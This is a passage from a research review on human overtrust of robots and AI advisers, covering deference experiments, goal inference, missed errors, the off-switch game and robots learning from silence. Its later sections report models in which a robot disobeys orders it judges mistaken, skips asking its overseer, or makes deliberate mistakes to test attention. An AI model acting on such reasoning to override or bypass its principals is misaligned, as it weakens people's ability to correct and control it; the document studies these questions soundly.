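Participants in the drone task could not look at the symbol again. People resisted advice much more in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), where they could check it against evidence in front of them. They used a guide to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university.

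In the easier rounds, where all the evidence was visible, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These rates cover all trials with AI advice, and much of that advice was correct. In a model restricted to wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, still far below the 53% of correct answers that people seem to have abandoned in the drone task.

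Kahn and colleagues also give a doubtful figure for undertrust. They report that people rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make undertrust a bigger problem than overtrust. But only about half of the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject around nine tenths of the correct advice. The count probably includes trials in which the advice matched a person's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

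*Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) reports that most of a group of 22 Swedish secondary students accepted a robot's wrong answer to a geometry problem they were able to solve. All 22 knew the relevant theorem from class and showed that they could find the correct answer, which was that one angle was twice another. The robot insisted that it was four times as large. Three students agreed immediately, 11 gave in after a debate, and eight held out.

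Unlike the aircraft adviser, the robot in this study kept arguing. It had six prepared arguments, some false and others true but irrelevant, and it ended by asking the student to choose between the two solutions. González-Oliveras and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have agreed just to end the discussion. With only 22 students, the true rate of giving in could be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. Students who considered themselves good at maths resisted more, and those who often used AI chatbots resisted less, but the sample is too small to establish either link.

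People seem to defer to robots much less when a question has no correct answer. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people chose which of two words better described a set of pictures that both words fitted about equally well. Two robots then gave their opinions. People changed their answer in 22.7% of trials when both robots disagreed with them, but in only 1% to 3% when one robot disagreed and the other agreed. No one faced a lone robot, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 22.7% came from being outnumbered.

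### Moral advice from robots and humans

Military cadets in another study were openly sceptical of a robot's moral judgement, but as a group they moved towards its advice as often as towards a human's. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (4 million deaths).

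The cadets first chose on their own. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Next, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 who had changed the first time, 28 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

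In their written explanations, cadets advised by a robot often questioned whether it could judge moral matters at all. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No cadet with a human adviser raised that doubt, although one called his adviser an idiot. The doubters may mostly have been among the half of cadets who never moved towards the robot's first recommendation, so it is unclear whether people obeyed a robot whose moral judgement they distrusted.

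The argument in the advice may also have persuaded cadets, regardless of who gave it. Several cadets said they switched because their new option had the fewest deaths, which they could have seen for themselves in the list of options. The robot did not speak during the dilemma, and its text was the same as the human's. The study had no group without advice, so it can't show how many cadets would have changed their minds just from being asked again. The groups were also so small that the robot's true influence could have been about 25 percentage points higher or lower than the human's.

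The drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser, so they cannot show that people defer to robots more than to other people. The aircraft study did have one, and members of the public switched answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Part of what looks like overtrust in robots may be a general willingness to take advice.

### When deferring is reasonable

Suppose a person is right with probability h and a robot with probability r, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

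r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)]

When a person and a robot disagree, the robot is more likely than not to be right exactly when its accuracy, r, is greater than the person's, h. Someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of being right and the robot an 80% chance should therefore switch, because by those estimates the robot will be right in 73% of their disagreements. In the drone task, r was actually 50% and h about 72%, so the robot was right in only 28% of disagreements. Whether people were reasonable to switch depends on what they could have known about r.

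The participants could have known very little about how reliable the robot was. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that it was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would also have disagreed in about a third of the rounds, because the participants made so many mistakes. The chance of exactly six disagreements in 12 rounds is about 23% for a robot that guesses and 10% for the accurate one, so six disagreements should only roughly double the odds that the robot was guessing. A person who began fairly sure that the robot was good at the task had no strong reason to change their mind.

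Participants overtrusted the robot in Wagner and Nayyar's sense, because they underestimated how likely it was to be wrong. But much of the blame belongs to the introduction, in which the robot claimed an ability it did not have. The experiments are better evidence that people will accept such a claim than that they will ignore signs of failure. If participants had learned the right answer after each round, they could have discovered that the robot lacked this ability, and continuing to defer to it would have been much harder to justify.

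Information about testing can partly replace feedback. Kahn and colleagues told participants in some rounds that their adviser had been extensively tested, and in others that testing was still under way. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the comparison group from the public switched almost equally often in both cases. The cadets' training may explain this difference, but Kahn and colleagues also surveyed them three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar.

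The more likely answer is also not always the safer one to act on. If taking a medicine an hour early is dangerous and taking it an hour late is harmless, the user in the video should wait until five even if the robot is probably right. They should also look at the prescription, which takes a minute and does not require them to decide whose memory is better.

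## Why a robot's wrong guess about a goal is hard to catch

A household robot's wrong guess about a person's goal can be hard to catch because the robot often works unwatched, and the result can look as if it did the task correctly. When people steer a robot and watch it closely, they catch many of these mistakes. People know what they want, so wrong guesses about their goals should be among the easiest robot mistakes to catch. By contrast, people who defer to a robot about a photograph or the time of a medication may not be sure of the answer themselves.

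### How a robot infers a goal

A common method of goal inference uses Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of each explanation as evidence comes in. The robot starts with a list of candidate goals and gives each one a prior, which is its probability before the person does anything. It then observes an action and favours the goals under which that action makes sense:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × exp(β × V)

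P(goal | action) is the probability of a goal given the action, and P(goal) is the prior. V is the action's value for that goal, for example the progress it makes toward the goal minus the effort it takes. β, which is at least zero, sets how strongly the robot assumes that people choose good actions. At zero, the robot learns nothing from actions, while at high values one slightly odd action can almost rule a goal out. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

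*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version for a robot arm that people steer with a game controller. This version divides exp(β × V) by the sum of the same expression over every action the person could have taken towards that goal. The short version gives the same answer when this sum is equal for all the goals, as the following example assumes.

Suppose someone puts a cup down by the sink, and the robot's candidate goals are washing it and refilling it. In the past, 70% of cups left there were for washing, so the priors are 0.7 and 0.3. Putting the cup there has a value of 1 for washing and 0.5 for refilling, because the kettle is further along the counter. With β = 2, the results are:

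Washing: 0.7 × exp(2 × 1) ≈ 5.17

Refilling: 0.3 × exp(2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

Washing gets 5.17 of a total of 5.99, or 86%, so the robot washes the cup. But this time the person wanted more tea. The robot calculated correctly, but even if its numbers are accurate, it will guess wrong about 14% of the time.

More evidence can reverse the conclusion. If the person then switches on the kettle, an action with a value of 2 for refilling and 0 for washing, the probability of refilling rises from 14% to 90%. But by then the robot may have thrown away the tea bag.

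### When the right goal is not on the list

The update can only shift probability among the goals on the robot's list. Suppose the cup holds water that a child is using for painting, and the person wants the robot to leave it alone. If the list contains only washing and refilling, their probabilities still add up to 100%, and the robot can be 86% confident in one of them even though both are wrong.

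*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes an incomplete or inaccurate list of goals as the more realistic case. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) deliberately tested an incomplete list. People steered a simulated arm towards a goal that was missing from the robot's list, then gave five demonstrations so that the robot could learn it.

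In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes new goals as the task goes on. To keep the list short, the system drops any goal that the model proposed only once, so a person's more unusual goals are probably the most likely to be missing. To compensate, the system caps its confidence in any goal at 95% and stops helping when the person's steering doesn't fit any goal on the list. The second safeguard works only while somebody is steering, so it can't stop a robot that is tidying a kitchen alone.

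Spoken instructions do not remove the problem. According to *CLARA* (2026), AI models that handle both images and text tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and often produce something very different from what the person wanted. The researchers propose having the models ask clarifying questions, but have not yet tested this on moving robots.

### Assistants that guessed wrong

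Wrong guesses can make an assistant worse than no assistant. In *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 13 people remotely controlled a mobile robot in tasks such as fetching a jar of pasta and pouring it into a container. Without help, they succeeded within the time limit in 76% of attempts. With two older kinds of assistant, which inferred the target from how close the robot's gripper was to each object, success fell to 40% and 45%. With Casper, which uses a vision-language model to infer the goal, success was 89%.

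In a separate test on recorded movements, the older methods sometimes chose to pour the pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it than to the pan. Movement towards an object is usually good evidence that a person wants it, but common sense was a better guide here.

Participants noticed that the older assistants were getting things wrong, but this did not recover the lost time. One complained that the inferred intent was "always wrong" and wondered whether the robot might speed up and hit them. Some failures were execution errors, such as pressing the wrong spot, so wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole drop.

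Casper did badly in Fu and colleagues' experiment, where 12 people steered a robot arm through tabletop tasks. It often inferred the wrong task, and people had to keep overriding it until it found the right one. They said it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." Casper may have performed so much worse than in the original study because this version ran on a different AI model and a different robot.

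Conditions in both studies were close to ideal for catching a wrong guess. People held the controls, had a task the experimenters had given them and had nothing else to attend to. Casper also asks for confirmation before it acts.

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, studied a harder case, a household robot that moves objects without being asked. They tested it only on simulated people. Between 20% and 47% of the robot's moves were wrong, depending on how they simulated the person and whether the robot was helping with a current goal or preparing for a future one. Their robot still saved effort overall. But one earlier method, which had looked good when tested against fixed recordings of human behaviour, created about 1.6 extra actions for every action the person would normally have taken. Each wrong move left the home in a state that method's robot had not learned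 to handle, which led to more wrong moves.

In the more realistic version of the simulation, a language model played the person, and the software alerted it to each unexpected move. Because the simulated person noticed every misplaced object, the study can't show how many errors a real person would miss.

### Why a wrong goal can go unnoticed

A robot's wrong guess about a goal is hard to catch because the result can look like a success. If a robot washes a cup that someone wanted refilled, it leaves a clean cup by the sink, without the noise and mess of a dropped glass.

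People can react to a robot's obvious error without correcting it. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) examined people's reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory, such as dropping a coffee capsule and then brewing plain water. About 98% of the errors drew a reaction, often a smile or leaning in to look, after an average delay of 19 seconds. People volunteered information about only 58% of the errors.

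A wrong goal can also produce the right behaviour for a while. A robot that washes every cup by the sink will seem to understand its owner until the owner leaves one there to refill. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes this problem in robots that learn from corrections. A correction may fix the robot's movement immediately, but a change in the surroundings can later expose another misunderstanding.

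Even someone watching a robot may not be able to tell what it is aiming for. An arm that takes the shortest path towards a tissue may look as if it is reaching for a cup beside the tissue. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Legible Shared Autonomy* with 20 people who steered a dot on a screen towards one of two neighbouring targets while software helped. The experimenters paused the trial halfway to the target and asked which target the software had inferred. With ordinary shortest-path help, people answered correctly in 54 of 100 trials, hardly better than guessing.

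Legible motion is movement that reveals its aim early, usually by exaggerating its direction. The robot reuses the goal-inference formula to pick movements that would be likely if a person were heading for the inferred goal and unlikely if they were heading for the most similar alternative. With legible motion, people named the right target in 96 or 99 of 100 trials, depending on how strongly the software favoured clarity over efficiency. In a second experiment, in which 15 people used a real robot arm, legible motion took 12% longer but reduced their steering effort by 27%.

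That reduction helps when the robot has guessed correctly. The researchers did not directly test what happens when it is confidently wrong, and they warn that clear, assertive movement could then make the mistake harder to ignore. People should catch a conspicuous mistake more easily, but the way the robot shares control may not help them. As the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the target, the weight of the person's steering falls from 60% to as little as 20%. Someone who realises late that the arm is heading for the wrong object would then have little control over it, although steering away should lower the robot's confidence and return some of that control. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by never giving their robot more than 10% of the control.

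Legible motion also works only if someone is watching the robot. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of people walking past a robot in a hallway, reports that distraction changes the effects of legible motion.

Finally, people may assume the robot has a reason for what it does. In the medication experiment, more people blamed the user's memory than blamed the robot. Someone who finds their cup washed may similarly decide it was dirty. This seems less likely when the person knows clearly what they want, because a robot can know more than they do about exits or medication schedules, but can hardly know better than they do whether they want tea.

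### Following a robot in circles

Even execution errors can be surprisingly hard to recognise. The table shows how people responded to the four failures that Robinette and colleagues dropped after the pilot runs for their maze experiments:

| What the robot did | How people responded in the pilot runs |
|---|---|
| Circled an obstacle | They realised it had failed only after several loops |
| Circled a large area | They could not tell until it had completed a loop, which could take minutes |
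| Searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again | Some followed it for more than 15 minutes |
| Came close to the exit, then kept driving into a wall | They did not understand that it was hitting the wall, or that it had failed |

Even in the main experiments, where the robot's failures were easier to recognise, at least eight of the 120 people it guided badly did not realise it had performed poorly. Another two said they trusted it because it moved quickly.

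If people miss failures like these, they may also miss goal errors, where the robot finishes the job without driving into anything. This is an inference, not a finding from the maze study, and it may not hold because people in the maze did not know where the exit was and so could not easily tell a search from a failure. The owner of the cup knows what they wanted and can recognise the mistake if they see it. Goal errors may therefore be harder to notice than execution errors but easier to recognise once noticed, and the pilot runs can't show which difference matters more.

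### The nearest thing to a direct test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied how much people trust a robot and measured how many of its wrong guesses about goals they catch. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes*, state that people who overtrust a robot monitor it less carefully and approve inappropriate behaviour. But they asked their 252 participants to look for mistakes in ten-second videos, so the study is a poor test of who would stop looking without that instruction.

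In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people at Yale each supervised a robot arm as it tried to place 64 shapes into holes that matched their colour. They could take hold of the arm and redirect it at any time. The robot was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the others. In half of its planned failures, it aimed for a hole of the wrong colour, which resembles a goal error. In the other half, it missed the holes altogether, which is an execution error.

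The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot more and therefore miss more of its errors, but they report that people missed 2.8% of the competent robot's errors and 11.3% of the incompetent one's. These figures conflict with others in the paper. The researchers set the incompetent robot to fail 48 times in 64 trials. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, about five of the some 21 trials that nobody corrected would contain errors, which is roughly 26%, whereas the paper gives 4.1%.

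The figures for both robots are consistent if the paper swapped the labels of two measures. People would then have missed 7.1% of the competent robot's errors and 4.1% of the incompetent robot's, a difference in the direction the researchers had originally expected. That would be modest evidence that people check a better robot less carefully, but the researchers have not confirmed that the labels were swapped.

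When the arm moved efficiently or legibly, people typically stopped the competent robot with about 15% of its path left and the incompetent one with only about 5% left, which does not suggest complacency. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. A follow-up, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), found that a robot can work out what a person wants sooner by using the timing of that person's corrections.

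Legible motion did not measurably improve people's accuracy in the Yale experiment. The groups may have been too small to show an effect, but the supervisors were also able to wait until the arm's goal was obvious. An early sign of the goal would probably help people more when they have other things to do.

The study does not report separate results for wrong colours and missed holes, so it can't show whether goal errors were harder to catch. Its participants also watched the robot constantly and believed they would earn more if it succeeded. Their catch rates, at least 89% on either reading, are probably much higher than those of someone cooking dinner while a robot tidies the next room.

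### How missed errors add up

The share of a robot's actions that end in an uncaught error depends on how often it is wrong and how often people catch it:

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the chance of noticing an error, times the chance of then recognising it as a mistake, times the chance of then acting in time. The numbers in this table are an illustration, not measurements:

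| | Less reliable robot, attentive person | More reliable robot, inattentive person |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of noticing | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of recognising | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of acting in time | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Catch rate | 73% | 24% |
| Uncaught errors | 2.7% | 3.8% |

The second robot makes half as many errors, but about 40% more errors get through. To do no worse than with the first robot, the person would have to catch about 46% of the second robot's errors (1 − 2.7/5). If the person had stayed as attentive as before, about 1.4% of the second robot's actions would have ended in an uncaught error. The person's drop in attention amplifies the harm by a factor of 2.8, assuming that all errors are equally harmful.

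Overtrust can amplify errors this much only if the person was careful to begin with. Halving a robot's error rate leads to more uncaught errors only if the share that people miss more than doubles. If people already miss more than half, that share can't double, so the more reliable robot is safer even if they stop watching it.

In the Yale experiment, the more reliable robot was safer. With the labels swapped, about 1.8% of the competent robot's trials ended in an uncaught error, compared with 3.1% of the incompetent robot's. With the figures as published, the rates are 0.7% and 8.5%. But the competent robot made only a third as many errors, and its supervisors were still attentive. Overtrust could still amplify errors in homes, where people may check a robot less and less as it keeps working well.

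Watching more closely has a downside, because people also block correct help. In the Yale experiment, they needlessly corrected the competent robot in 9.8% of the trials in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent one. These needless corrections occurred in about 7% of all the competent robot's trials, several times the share that ended in an uncaught error. Whether closer watching is still worthwhile depends on the stakes. Stopping a robot from washing a dirty cup wastes a few seconds, but failing to stop it from recycling someone's tax papers could create days of work for them.

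## What a robot learns when nobody objects

A robot that learns from people's corrections may also learn from their silence. If a person doesn't object when it washes a cup, it can treat that as evidence that they wanted it washed. This inference is sensible if the person is watching, but if they have stopped checking, one missed error can lead to many more.

### Robots that are unsure what people want

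Many robots treat a push from a person as a disturbance, so they give way safely and then return to what they were doing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treated pushes as evidence about what the person wants, since people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrong. Robots that learned this way did the task better, and people were more satisfied with them.

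An assistance game is a more general model of the same idea. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot take turns acting towards the person's objective, which only the person knows. The robot gives each possible objective a probability and updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions, as in goal inference.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small game to study when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows U, either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

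A person who judges perfectly stops the action exactly when U is negative. Waiting then keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero, so it is worth at least as much as either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

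| What the robot does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Waits for a perfect judge | 6 |
| Waits for someone who stops 30% of harmful actions and no good ones | 6 − 0.7 × 4 = 3.2 |

A perfect judge adds 4 points, and the inattentive person adds only 1.2.

This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the person might stop it by mistake. But designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose a useful action to propose.

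### When the person judges badly

A robot can be wrong to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

In the example above, suppose the person stops a share c of harmful actions and a share m of good ones. Waiting is then worth

6(1 − m) − 4(1 − c) = 2 + 4c − 6m

This is better than acting at once only if c is more than 1.5 times m. For example, if someone stops 30% of harmful actions, the robot would do better to ignore them only if they also stop more than 20% of good ones. The supervisors in the Yale experiment caught most errors and made few needless corrections, so they would easily meet this condition.

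A person who overtrusts a robot seldom stops anything, so m is close to zero and waiting for them does no harm, but it also does little good. If they stop 5% of harmful actions, waiting adds only 0.2 points. The game also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Freedman and Gleave for the claim that the main results depend on this assumption. If each pause carried a 0.3-point penalty for the person's time, a robot trying to do its best for this person would stop consulting them.

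Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model poor judgement as random noise, which makes people stop some good actions as well as allow some harmful ones. Overtrust mainly makes people allow harmful ones. In the example, waiting is worth 3.3 with a noisy person who allows 73% of good actions and 27% of harmful ones, and 3.2 with the inattentive person. However, an action that the noisy person allows is good 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the inattentive person. A robot with the wrong model of people's mistakes could therefore wait at the right times and still be too confident that an allowed action is good.

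Garber and colleagues studied people who judge perfectly but lack some of the facts. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and only the assistant can see whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system. Only the person knows which version they have. Running the right code is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old version (−5), and old code does little on the new version (−1). If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on the old version and agreeing on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

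So an assistant can have a good reason not to ask even a perfectly rational person. Sharing information solves this if either side can pass on everything it knows, because the other can then safely make the decision. But Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person only somewhat more information can make the assistant defer less.

### Obeying orders that may be mistaken

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who gives a robot an order at every step, sometimes the wrong one. A robot that always obeys repeats all the person's mistakes. A robot that infers what the person wants from all their orders so far can recognise some orders as mistakes and do something better. Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot of this second kind does at least as well on average as an obedient one, if its model of the person is correct.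 The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

In simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten features that the person might care about. It mostly obeyed at first, but obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

This worked badly when the robot's model left out features that mattered. The robot then disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed blindly. It could follow an order only if some set of preferences in its model made that order the best choice, and with features missing, fewer orders met that condition. For example, a robot whose model includes speed but not noise can't explain an order to vacuum slowly while a baby sleeps. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient than necessary, but still did better than a blindly obedient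 one.

Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot test its own model. It obeyed the first ten orders regardless, and checked how many it would have obeyed if each had been the first order it received. A robot with the right features should nearly always obey a first order. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

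No people took part in the study. The simulated person never stopped giving orders, and their mistakes didn't depend on how well the robot had been doing. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models improve, but that is little help when the owner isn't there to give orders.

### Corrections that fit none of the robot's goals

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of features missing from the model of a robot arm that learns from people's pushes. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup of coffee, and its model includes the cup's height above the table but not its tilt. Someone turns the cup upright and happens to lower the arm slightly. A robot that assumes every push concerns something in its model will conclude that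 the person wants the cup lower.

Their method compares the actual push, u, with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the features in the model by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much people are assumed to mind the effort. β plays the same role as in the goal inference formula, but the robot now estimates it from each push instead of using a fixed value. Someone who wants the cup lower will push almost straight down, so the gap between u and u* is small and β is high. If they push mostly sideways, β is low, which suggests they care about something the model leaves out. The robot turns β into a probability that its model can explain the push, and the lower that probability, the less it learns from the push.

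Twelve people corrected the arm in four household tasks, with the robot running both this method and an older one with a fixed β. When the robot's model included the feature that needed correcting, the two methods did about equally well. When the model lacked it, the robot's behaviour ended up significantly closer to what people were trying to teach under the new method. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids unintended learning but still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

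The method can fail when a person's actions happen to fit a goal in the model that isn't the person's own. In a related test, 12 people guided the arm by hand and tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the model did not include. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, which was a goal in the model. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. More varied examples reduced this confidence, but a robot at home may not get them.

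Bobu and colleagues' robot changes its estimate only when someone pushes it, so it can't mistake silence for approval. But it also learns nothing from a person who watches carefully and is satisfied.

### Reading silence as approval

Silence does carry information about an attentive person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes the broader point that what people choose not to do is also evidence. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it. But silence is a choice only if the person knows there is something to object to.

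Suppose a robot is 60% sure of its goal. It assumes that people object to a wrong action 80% of the time and never object to a right one. After n silences, its confidence is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2ⁿ)

If people in fact object to only 30% of wrong actions, the 0.2 should be 0.7:

| Silences in a row | Robot's confidence | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 75% |
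| 3 | 99.5% | 81% |

After the person stays silent three times, the robot estimates the chance that it has the wrong goal at about 1 in 190, but the actual chance is almost 1 in 5.

Even 81% may be too high, because the calculation treats the silences as independent. Suppose the person objects to 30% of wrong actions because they are home on 30% of afternoons and notice everything when they are home. Three silences on the same afternoon then justify only 68% confidence, the same as one silence would, because they probably all have the same cause.

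When a person misses an error, they suffer the harm from it, and their silence amplifies the problem in a second way by making the robot more confident in the wrong goal. The robot is then more likely to repeat the error and less likely to check first. Suppose that each action is again worth +10 or −10, and that pausing for a possible objection loses 0.5 points. A pause gains 10 points for each harmful action the person stops, so the robot initially values it at 10 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2 points. After two silences, it values a pause at only about 0.2 points and stops pausing. But given the true 30% objection rate, it still has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and another pause would be worth about 0.7 points, so it should have kept pausing.

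The off-switch game can't show this process because it is played only once. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which studies people with limited rationality, also leaves repeated interaction to future work.

### Learning from people who do not step in

Some current methods do learn from silence. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that when a supervisor chooses not to take over, the robot's actions were already good enough. In their model, the chance that someone takes over is

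Φ(value of their own action − value they expect from the robot − effort)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they decide based on the action they expect. Suppose their own action is worth 2, the effort of taking over is 1, and the robot is about to do something worth 0. If they expect that action, they take over 84% of the time. If they overtrust the robot and expect an action worth 1.8, they take over only 21% of the time, even though the robot's action is the same.

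The model can therefore represent overtrust, and the robot tries to learn people's expectations along with the task. The method performed best or tied for best on all four simulated tasks. But the simulated supervisors based their expectations on how the robot actually behaved, so these tests do not show how well the method works when people expect too much of the robot.

A method called RLIF penalises the robot whenever someone intervenes, so that it learns to avoid interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that RLIF works well when interventions are highly informative but performs worse as they become less informative, because avoiding interventions does not fully determine the right behaviour. An overtrusting supervisor would probably make this problem worse, because the robot would escape the penalty both when it does the task well and when it makes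 mistakes that nobody notices.

Even attentive people do not object to every bad action. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot in three tasks. The robot's actions just before people stepped in were about as good as its actions at other times. People tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while. A robot that treats every action before an intervention as approved will therefore learn from some bad ones. The corrections were often poor too, so *Q-OIL* uses them as hints about what to try and uses a separate measure of success to determine what works. A robot guessing what its owner wants may have no such measure.

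*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also does not assume that corrections are ideal. It turns each correction into comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Comparisons built from the behaviour after the person stepped in were particularly useful for inferring goals.

After their Yale experiment, Wang and colleagues advised researchers to be more cautious about treating silence as approval when the robot is highly competent. If their paper did swap two labels, people missed a larger share of the competent robot's errors, so silence was slightly weaker evidence about that robot. But an uncorrected action was still more likely to be right if the competent robot had done it (97% against 89%), because that robot made fewer mistakes. Wang and colleagues also consider a missed correction more harmful to learning than a needless one, which still shows the robot the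 right goal.

### Telling approval from inattention

A robot could try to estimate how attentive a person is instead of assuming that they catch 80% of errors, but approval and inattention both produce silence. Suppose someone objects to 12 of a robot's 100 actions. The robot may have been wrong 15 times with a person who catches 80% of errors, or 40 times with a person who catches 30%. Both would produce 12 objections on average, so the robot can't tell from the count which is true.

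Accounting for this uncertainty helps somewhat. Suppose the robot in the earlier example initially assigns equal probability to the person catching 80% or 30% of errors. After three silences, it assigns its goal a probability of about 90% instead of 99.5%. But the probability that the person catches only 30% of errors has risen only from 50% to 55%, so the robot has learned very little about their attention.

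The robot could also watch the person. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) used the facial reactions of people watching an automated agent to estimate how well it was doing, with some early success. But those people were there to watch, and their pay depended on the agent's performance. With a camera, a robot could at least detect when nobody is in the room. However, people can look at a robot without checking it. Many volunteers in the smoke experiment looked almost only at the robot and still followed it.

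A robot could measure attention more directly by making deliberate mistakes. Ten would usually be enough to distinguish someone who catches 80% of them from someone who catches 30%. Wang and colleagues also suggest occasional low-stakes mistakes, but to discourage people from needlessly correcting a competent robot. Testing people with deliberate mistakes could overestimate how often they catch goal errors, because someone who notices a spoon in the wrong drawer may still miss a plausible misreading of what they wanted. The robot could instead ask the person to confirm its guess, so that it at least gets an answer.

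Sometimes evidence of a mistake comes later. If the owner takes their tax papers back out of the recycling an hour after the robot put them there, the robot can infer that it was wrong and that the owner's earlier silence wasn't approval. To revise its conclusions, it would have to remember which ones it drew from silence. A washed cup leaves no such evidence, because the owner who wanted more tea will probably just refill it.

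As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how much an overtrusting person's silence misleads a robot about that person's goals. Korkmaz and Bıyık cite earlier research in which a robot estimates a person's trust, which it can't observe directly, and plans around that estimate. A similar robot could allow for people objecting less as they trust it more, but it would need evidence besides their silence to tell whether that trust was justified.

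## Apologies, explanations and requests for confirmation

A robot that learns little from people's silence could instead apologise for a mistake, explain what it is doing, or ask whether it has guessed correctly. Apologies, explanations and attentive behaviour can all make people rely on a robot more, but there is little evidence that they help people tell when it is wrong. Asking for confirmation only when unsure is more selective, but the robot will not ask when it is confident in a wrong guess.

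Judging any of these measures requires knowing how often people rely on the robot when it is right and how often they do so when it is wrong. Suppose a message persuades 30 more people in every 100 to follow a robot, whether or not its directions are good. If the robot is right 90% of the time, 27 of them get good directions and three get bad ones. The message is then worth using unless bad directions harm a person more than nine times as much as good ones help, as they might in a fire.

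### Apologising at the right moment

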